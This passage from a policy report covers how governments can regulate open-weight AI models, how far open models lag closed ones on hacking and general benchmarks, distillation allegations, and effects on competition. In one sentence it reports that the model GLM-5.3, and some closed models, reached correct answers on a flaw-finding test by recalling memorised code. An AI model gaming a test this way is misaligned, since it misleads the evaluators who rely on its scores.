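A company that only rents out machines knows who pays and how many chips they use, but it normally doesn't see which model is running or what the customer asks. Inspecting customers' activity would expose confidential data from hospitals and law firms, and encryption can prevent it. The company's practical duty is to verify its customers' identities and keep records for investigators. The US Commerce Department proposed this for foreign customers of American clouds in January 2024, along with reports on foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

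Most existing compute controls address the earlier problem of who can train a model. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies get around the restrictions by renting chips in the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. According to the paper, the Remote Access Security Act would probably require more customer checks if Congress passes it.

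Such controls could slow development of the Hangzhou company's next model. They do little to limit the use of one it has already published, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and users can choose other hardware. TechNode reports that MiniMax's new M4, for example, supports Chinese-made chips.

### The businesses that use the model

The recruitment agency in Lyon is easy to regulate because it has an address, employees and a reputation, and French authorities can inspect it wherever the model came from. Under the AI Act, the agency is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system professionally. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system helps make decisions about them. The omnibus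 postponed these duties for recruitment tools to December 2027.

If the agency builds the tool itself, it also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before using it. These duties apply even if the Chinese developer is missing or unhelpful. The agency may well decide that a poorly documented model is too much work, which gives the developer a commercial reason to improve its documentation.

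These duties apply equally to tools built on closed models, so they don't favour either kind of developer. They depend on what the model is used for. An agency that uses the same model to write advertisements has few duties under the Act, and a person who uses it for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

Governments can also ban a named model from their own computers, and can enforce the ban because they control the machines. On 31 January 2025 Texas banned DeepSeek's app on state-owned devices, and four days later Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove the company's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. These bans mainly address the risk of sending government data to China, which a locally run copy avoids. They are easier to apply to an app than to a derivative model with a different name. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search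 company, published a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 as R1 1776, which a procurement officer who searched only for "DeepSeek" could have missed.

### Laws against particular uses and tools

A private user in Britain who runs a downloaded model is not regulated as a provider, host or deployer, but the criminal law still applies. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whatever software is used. British law also prohibits making or possessing indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, whether they were produced by a hosted service or a downloaded model.

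Britain has gone further by making the tool itself illegal. The Crime and Policing legislation introduced in 2025 makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers a model fine-tuned for that purpose, but not a general image model merely because it could be misused. Police who find such a fine-tuned model on a seized computer can bring a charge even if its owner has deleted the images. The government later added a way for authorised organisations to test models for this ability, because testers who produced such an image would otherwise have committed a crime.

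The AI Act's new ban on systems that generate abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies mainly to companies and other suppliers. For individuals, the EU relies on national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent if this is likely to cause them serious harm. Also in 2024, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's child abuse directive to expressly cover AI-generated material.

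Laws of this kind suit open weights well because a court can apply them even if nobody controls the model. But offenses are hard to detect. A hosted service may notice a user's requests and report them, while a model running offline leaves no record outside the user's computer. Police usually need a tip-off, a victim or shared files to find the offender, so they act only after the harm is done. They may never catch an offender who lives in a country that won't cooperate.

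### Where a rule would do most

Rules for hosts and businesses probably cover the largest share of ordinary use of the biggest models, since few people own the machines to run them and companies that want customers tend to obey the law. Documentation checks at the hub and deployer duties are cheap for these hosts and businesses, and hard to avoid without giving up legitimate business. There are no good figures on how much open-weight use happens on private machines, but each improvement in small models moves more of it there.

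The same rules largely miss people who intend to break the law. A fraudster can download a 35-billion-parameter model from a mirror and run it at home. One who needs a larger model can rent chips with a stolen identity or from a cloud company in a country that doesn't check. Customer checks would still make renting chips harder and leave records, which is useful against careless criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

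Only the developer's home government can keep a dangerous model from all model hubs, cloud hosts and users, by stopping the upload. China now has a registration system that could do this, but as far as is publicly known, it has only used the system to approve models. If another government, such as France's or Britain's, considers a Chinese model too dangerous to publish, it can ask China to refuse approval. If China declines, that government can only limit the model's use by companies at home and prosecute the criminals it can find.

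## How quickly open-weight models match closed ones

A government that can't stop a foreign open-weight release may still have time to prepare for it, because open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. Most 2026 estimates of this capability lag fall between three and seven months. Whether a restriction on closed models gives defenders enough time can depend on which estimate is right.

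### How to measure the lag

To measure an open-weight model's lag, researchers find the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test and subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open weights − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

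The lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days, even with the same models and scores.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted partners, and laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't announced. Counting from the day a laboratory first had a model with a given ability would lengthen the lag, but outsiders rarely know that date.

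A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behind GPT-5.4 at 3.4 months. Both models scored about 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure how long open-weight developers would need to match that score.

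### How the test and the budget change the answer

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was ahead of leading closed models on one hacking test and well behind on another. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

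The gap between models also depends on the time limit. In another of Z.ai's tests, which Baptista and Chen describe for Reuters, the models had to develop attacks. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 181. With a six-hour limit, they finished 130 and 247. GLM-5.3 therefore finished 58 percent as many tasks as Mythos 5 under the shorter limit and 53 percent as many under the longer one.

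A model's token budget, the amount of text it may process while working, can have an even larger effect. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* compares models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of expert human work. For GPT-5.3 Codex the figure was 3.1 hours. It rose to 10.5 hours when the testers reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Among models released since 2024, this figure has doubled about every 5.7 months, so the increase is worth

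log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of ordinary progress. Some of it may come simply from having another try. Still, a tester who gave a closed model a generous budget and an open-weight model a small one could add months to the lag.

Models may also have memorised the answers. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular had also seen closed models do this, so memorised code can inflate scores for both open and closed models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

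Comparisons over several years are harder still, because a test that separated the models of 2024 may be too easy for those of 2026. High scores also don't guarantee usefulness. DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure when it came out in January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

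### The British and American hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI, the British institute, published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

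On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released in February. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and stalled around step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the best closed models of its time.

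AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network was probably more than 7 months. The two ranges overlap and come from only a few models, so they are modest evidence that the lag is shrinking.

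The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but for the price of one Opus run, an attacker could give GLM-5.2 nearly twice as many tokens or run V4-Pro about 70 times, which might reduce the lag. Extra attempts don't help a model that lacks the skill for the next step, though, and AISI could not tell whether the models stalled for that reason or because they lost track of a long plan.

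AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also don't show how long open-weight models would take to repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled on 16 July, was stronger than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the best closed models. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and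 seven.

Kimi scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. However, Kimi never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The two agencies did not convert these results into a gap in months. They disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so Kimi might compare better with the versions that ordinary customers use. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone.

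### Estimates of general ability

The lag looks shorter on general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. Its May 2026 update gave an average of four months for the year so far.

The average lag in the update depends heavily on what counts as a match. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

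Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. In addition, closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

Stanford University's AI Index compares scores instead of dates. Its 2025 edition used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one fell from 8.0 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The later lead was roughly 23 rating points, enough for voters to prefer the closed model about 53 percent of the time. But two models that seem almost equal in conversation may differ greatly in their ability to finish a 32-step attack.

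Even for GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag behind closed models range from about three to seven months. The table includes an assessment by CAISI (2026), which judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's.

| Comparison | Closest closed model | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.3 months |
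| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

### Measurements from autumn 2026

By late September, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in warning about open ones.

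Other testers found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

Outside hacking, the estimates vary just as much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a September test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. On Raschka's general index, the lag on 3 December was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

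Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in under a year.

Such projections have a poor record. In June Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Doubleword did not take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December Raschka's figure for the lag was still about three months.

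### Why open-weight developers catch up

Closed developers help others catch up by showing what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek worked out its own method, which rewarded the model for correct answers, and released R1 four months later. It published both the method and the weights, so other developers could build on them.

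Developers who trail the leaders also need less computing power to match an existing model, because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the total for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Its training compute is also below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Meanwhile, the leading closed developers can spend their larger budgets on the next advance, which helps keep them ahead.

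Some advances don't require a new base model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the government test. About two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. The two figures come from different testers, but a rise this large suggests that a developer can add a lot of hacking ability quickly.

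Distillation, or training a model on a closed model's answers, may shorten the work further. The answers can show how a stronger model plans a task, uses tools and corrects its mistakes. A closed provider can prohibit distillation in its terms and close suspicious accounts, but any answer useful to a customer may also be useful as training data.

### The distillation allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Decoder reports that the White House science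 adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

Anthropic's allegation is the most specific, and the company has account records to support it, though outsiders can't check them. Graphistry's allegation is weaker because the company doesn't run either of the closed models, and GPT-5.5 had been available for only about eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out.

Similar answers don't prove deliberate copying, because models also learn from AI-generated text on the web. DeepSeek gave this explanation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. The company denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data contained AI-generated text.

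The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. A plausible reason is that closed providers block many requests for working attacks, which leaves fewer answers of that kind to copy. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement in the same area a month later fits this explanation less well. Z.ai's account of post-training doesn't rule out distillation, since developers can also distil at that stage.

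### How much time a restriction leaves

Suppose a company gives a closed model with a new hacking ability only to trusted defenders. An open-weight model matches it L months later, and the defenders need D months to find and fix the flaws that the model can exploit. The restriction then leaves

L − D

months to spare. If L is between 4 and 7, as AISI found, and D is 6, the result is between −2 and 1. At −2, anyone can download the ability two months before the defenders have finished. At 1, the defenders finish a month early.

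The calculation should use the lag for the particular ability that worries the government. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag on a general index would give −3, but that index is weak evidence about hacking ability. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking gives 0 to 1, and the five months between Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 give −1.

The six-month value for D is an assumption. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The defenders still had to fix them, which can take years on old systems.

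L may also depend on the restriction itself. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, they can't learn from a model they can't query. Suppose this delays them by s months, so that the time to spare becomes

L + s − D.

If s is 3, the range moves from between −2 and 1 to between 1 and 4. A delay of two months would bring the worst case up to zero. But if the developers mainly use published methods and their own experiments, s is close to zero and the restriction gains almost nothing extra.

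Nobody has measured s, but the case of Mythos Preview suggests that it may be small when only one company restricts access. Anthropic limited access to the model, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it within the usual lag. Would-be distillers could instead use GPT-5.5, which had made a similar jump in hacking ability and which OpenAI offered through its API from 23 April. Restrictions would slow distillation much only if every company with a comparable model adopted them, and each would have a commercial reason not to.

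A restriction can also waste time if it shuts out defenders. When the US government's June order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, defenders who relied on them lost access as well. The first trusted partners waited two weeks to get Mythos back, while open-weight developers could keep working. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided in August to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. That delay gave defenders about that much extra time.

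## Effects on competition between closed and open providers

Open-weight models match a closed model's performance within months, so many customers have an alternative when a rule makes a closed model expensive, late or unreliable. Rules that burden one kind of provider more could therefore shift business to the other by raising compliance and data costs, delaying releases, creating fear of lawsuits, or adding the risk that a government suddenly forces a model offline.

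### Compliance and data costs

For models below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, the open-source waiver exempts developers from three duties, including writing technical documentation, that closed providers from outside the EU must still meet. These duties cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If they cost a hypothetical 1 million euros a year, they would take 0.01 percent of revenue from a company earning 10 billion euros and 10 percent from a start-up earning 10 million. The waiver is therefore worth most to a small open-weight developer competing with a small closed one. It hardly affects the leading developers, whose largest models are probably above the threshold.

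The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, imposed such costs on everyone when it took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that one week later, websites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent. The vendor market had become 17 percent more concentrated, and Google had lost less business than its smaller rivals.

Training data can cost far more than compliance paperwork. OpenAI and others pay publishers for licences, while a developer beyond the reach of the courts can train on the same articles without paying. The developer avoids this cost mainly because of where it is based, rather than because it publishes its weights. Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models, faces the same copyright claims as a closed European developer and also has to compete with free Chinese models.

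### Delay before release

The American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. OpenAI's wait with GPT-5.6 was shorter than 30 days. Suppose a closed developer expects open-weight rivals to match its new model five months after the planned launch. A 30-day delay would shorten its lead over free alternatives by a fifth, to four months. The lead would shrink less if the rivals learn partly by querying the released model, because they would also have to start later.

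Open-weight developers can lose more from a delayed release than closed companies can. If a developer were three months behind the closed companies and an agency held back its weights for another three, its lag would double, and a newer free model might replace its model before the agency allowed the release. The closed companies would gain from the delay, and so would open-weight developers in countries where the agency has no power.

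### Fear of lawsuits

Liability probably favours closed providers, because they can take over some of the customer's risk. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promise to defend many of their business customers if a rightsholder sues over a model's output. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets a licence that disclaims all liability. ComplexDiscovery adds that if the developer distilled the model from a closed one without permission, companies using it might also face intellectual property claims.

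The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, increases this difference between closed and open providers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries from defects even if nobody was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable, and may have no upstream supplier to share the cost of compensation.

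### The market after the June order

On 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

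*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls these announcements the market's reply to the order and says that "None of this was coincidence." The advertising probably was a response to the order. But Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, and it may have planned to release the model that week anyway.

An announcement also doesn't show that any customer moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The increase is very large, even though the second figure leaves out less popular models. But it began a year and a half before the order, and the article gives no figures for the weeks before and after 12 June.

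OpenRouter's token counts can give a misleading impression of revenue. Suppose 61 of every 100 tokens go to Chinese models and the rest to models priced like Claude Opus. At the prices in AISI's hacking tests, the Chinese models' share of spending would be about 46 percent if they all cost as much as GLM-5.2, and 2 percent if they cost as little as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some of that money would go to American companies that host the models.

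Large businesses also have different buying habits from OpenRouter's users. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American enterprises' API use in production. Its author works for Reflection, an American open-weight developer that benefits from concern about market concentration. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published the same total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in December 2025. If the Forum's figure comes from Menlo, it describes the market before the order.

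Specialists quoted at the time expected a modest shift. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin" prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, described the industry as "frozen in place" waiting for a more coherent policy. Both spoke two weeks after the order, when it was too early to know whether customers would stay away once Fable returned.

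Anthropic's own records could provide better evidence. American and foreign customers both went without Fable for 19 days, but after 1 July only the foreign ones had reason to fear that Washington would single them out again. If use recovered less among foreign customers than among American ones, fear of another order would be a likely cause. If both groups used Fable less, they might have preferred a cheaper or better model. Billing addresses would be accurate enough for this comparison.

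A company can also protect itself without leaving. Suppose it loses $10,000 for each day without its AI model and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of another 19-day shutdown. Its expected loss is

0.10 × 19 × $10,000 = $19,000 a year.

Keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup would be worth up to that amount to the company if it prevented the whole loss. The company could do this and still buy Fable every day. Downloads of open-weight models might therefore rise sharply after an order like the one in June while Anthropic's revenue barely changed.

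American businesses could also lose access to Chinese providers' services. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting against Chinese companies that steal intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions could stop an American business from paying Moonshot for API access to its Kimi models, but they would not disable a copy on the business's own servers.

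### A formal model of openness rules

A legal advantage for open models may also affect a developer's decision to publish. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which fine-tunes it for a particular task. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and what falling short will cost the generalist. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

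Openness is a number, ω, between 0 and 1. Near 0 the model is closed, and at 1 everything is public without restrictions. The regulator's threshold is θ, and the cost of falling below it is p. This could be a fine or the cost of duties that open models escape. The generalist's payoff is

U = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p (if ω < θ).

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also equals the total revenue. The generalist bargains for a share δ of that revenue. This share is worth less as the model becomes more open, but openness also improves the generalist's reputation, a benefit denoted by ε. The next two terms are the cost of documenting and releasing an open model and the cost of hosting a closed one. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but must pay more of the hosting cost.

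The generalist prefers meeting the threshold to staying closed when

p ≥ θ[(δ − ε − c)α₁ + α₀].

The bracketed term is the generalist's net loss from opening the model, which equals lost revenue plus release costs, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. A stricter definition of open source therefore needs a larger penalty to enforce it.

For example, suppose α₀ is 1, α₁ is 1.2, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05. These values are invented, and the example holds the revenue split and final performance fixed, though both can change in the full game. The bracket then equals 1.42. The generalist opens the model once the penalty reaches about 0.28 if the threshold is 0.2, or 0.43 if the threshold is 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, the penalty would have to reach 0.57, but the generalist earns only 0.54 from a closed model before any penalty, so it would withdraw the model instead.

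Qiu and colleagues find three possible outcomes. If the initial model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves a model that the generalist would otherwise have kept closed. If the model is strong, opening it mostly transfers income from the generalist to the specialist, which then invests more in improving it. If the openness threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed.

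One proposal is to make the definition of open source only as strict as the penalty can support, and to adjust both as models improve. This suggests that the AI Act's waiver won't persuade a leading closed company to publish its best model, because the paperwork saved would be tiny compared with the revenue lost. The waiver is more likely to influence a developer with a weaker model and little revenue to lose.

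The game is less useful for predicting who wins customers. It has only one generalist, so no closed company competes with an open one. It also assumes that every company has to pay the penalty, but p is effectively zero for a developer that a regulator can't reach. Qiu and colleagues also leave out safety risks and represent openness as a single number, although a developer may publish its weights and hide its data.

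### Who gains from stricter rules

Uneven rules arguably give foreign open-weight developers an advantage, and export controls are the strongest examples. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the abandoned Diffusion Rule excluded published weights, which gave countries under restrictions a reason to favour open models. The June order had a similar effect because it made an American subscription look less dependable. Ordinary safety paperwork is a much weaker example, since it neither excludes customers nor adds much to the price.

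On another reading, large closed companies benefit when governments regulate releases strictly. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. On 22 July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise their costs and entrench a few American providers. The start-ups have an interest in cheap models, but their economic argument is sound, because removing the cheapest substitute lets the remaining sellers charge more.

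Whether a rule has this effect depends on its design. A licensing threshold that covers only the few most capable releases would leave most free competitors on the market, while an identity check for every download would hurt nearly all of them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. When equally capable weights are already public, restricting one provider does little except move its customers elsewhere.

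Regulation can also help the companies it burdens, because business customers pay for assurance. The clearest case is China, where more than 700 generative models had completed their official filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and products must display their filing numbers. A developer that skips the filing loses business customers who need a filed model. In Europe, companies like the recruitment agency in Lyon may likewise pay more for a well-documented model. Any open-weight developer can gain this advantage by supplying the documents, even where the law exempts it from doing so.

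The three readings concern different customers. A hospital worried about lawsuits may prefer a closed provider for its legal promises, while a foreign ministry worried about the US government may prefer a downloaded model for the same kind of work. The same rule could push the hospital toward closed providers and the ministry toward open-weight models.

### The July 2026 letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of 24 July, brought the capture argument to Washington. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. It also defends distillation as a common technique and calls for targeted laws against its unlawful use. It argues that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as among models.

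Nvidia and AMD sell the chips people need to run a downloaded model, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face. Microsoft, CoreWeave and Together AI can charge for hosting. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that buy AI, and Uber and DoorDash use it. All of these companies gain when the model itself is free, because customers have more money left for the products and services that go with it. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish models of their own.

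OpenAI, Google and Amazon were not among the 25 signatories of the letter's first version, but all three signed the later one. OpenAI and Google have an obvious commercial reason to want restrictions on free rivals, so their signatures are evidence against the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which every closed company lobbies for such rules. The evidence is weak because both companies also publish some open-weight models and the letter commits them to nothing.

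Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that open weights increase access, competition and customer control, but disputed the claim that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

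Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow its Chinese rivals. A testing rule would bind Anthropic too, but a closed developer that fails a test can add safeguards and try again, while an open-weight developer may have no safeguard that survives release. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the tests, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular model is safe to publish.

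The letter never mentions China, which obscures a division among its supporters over Chinese models. In a commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that these models are displacing American open-source developers. If so, a company like Reflection loses customers to Kimi and Qwen, while a cloud company can profit from hosting all three. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, which would help Reflection while letting start-ups keep using Kimi.

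### What countries gain from open weights

Governments worried about losing access have their own reasons to choose open weights. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. The count ends in June 2026, so it can't show a response to the order. Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months.

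Most national models with a known base are fine-tuned from foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama is the most common. Qwen is the base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. Governments may choose more cautiously than individual developers, or their older projects may date from before Chinese models became popular.

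Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report says that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer", the part a country builds on top of someone else's model. Google can't withdraw the copy Ukraine already has, but Ukraine still relies on Google or another developer for a better model.

| How a country gets its model | If the provider cuts off access | If the developer stops publishing weights |
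|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | Loses the model at once | Can buy newer models as long as the provider allows it |
| Open-weight model on a foreign host | Can move to another host | Keeps the current model, which falls behind |
| Open-weight model on its own machines | Keeps using it | Keeps the current model, which falls behind |
| Model trained from scratch at home | Keeps using it | Can continue, usually from a lower level |

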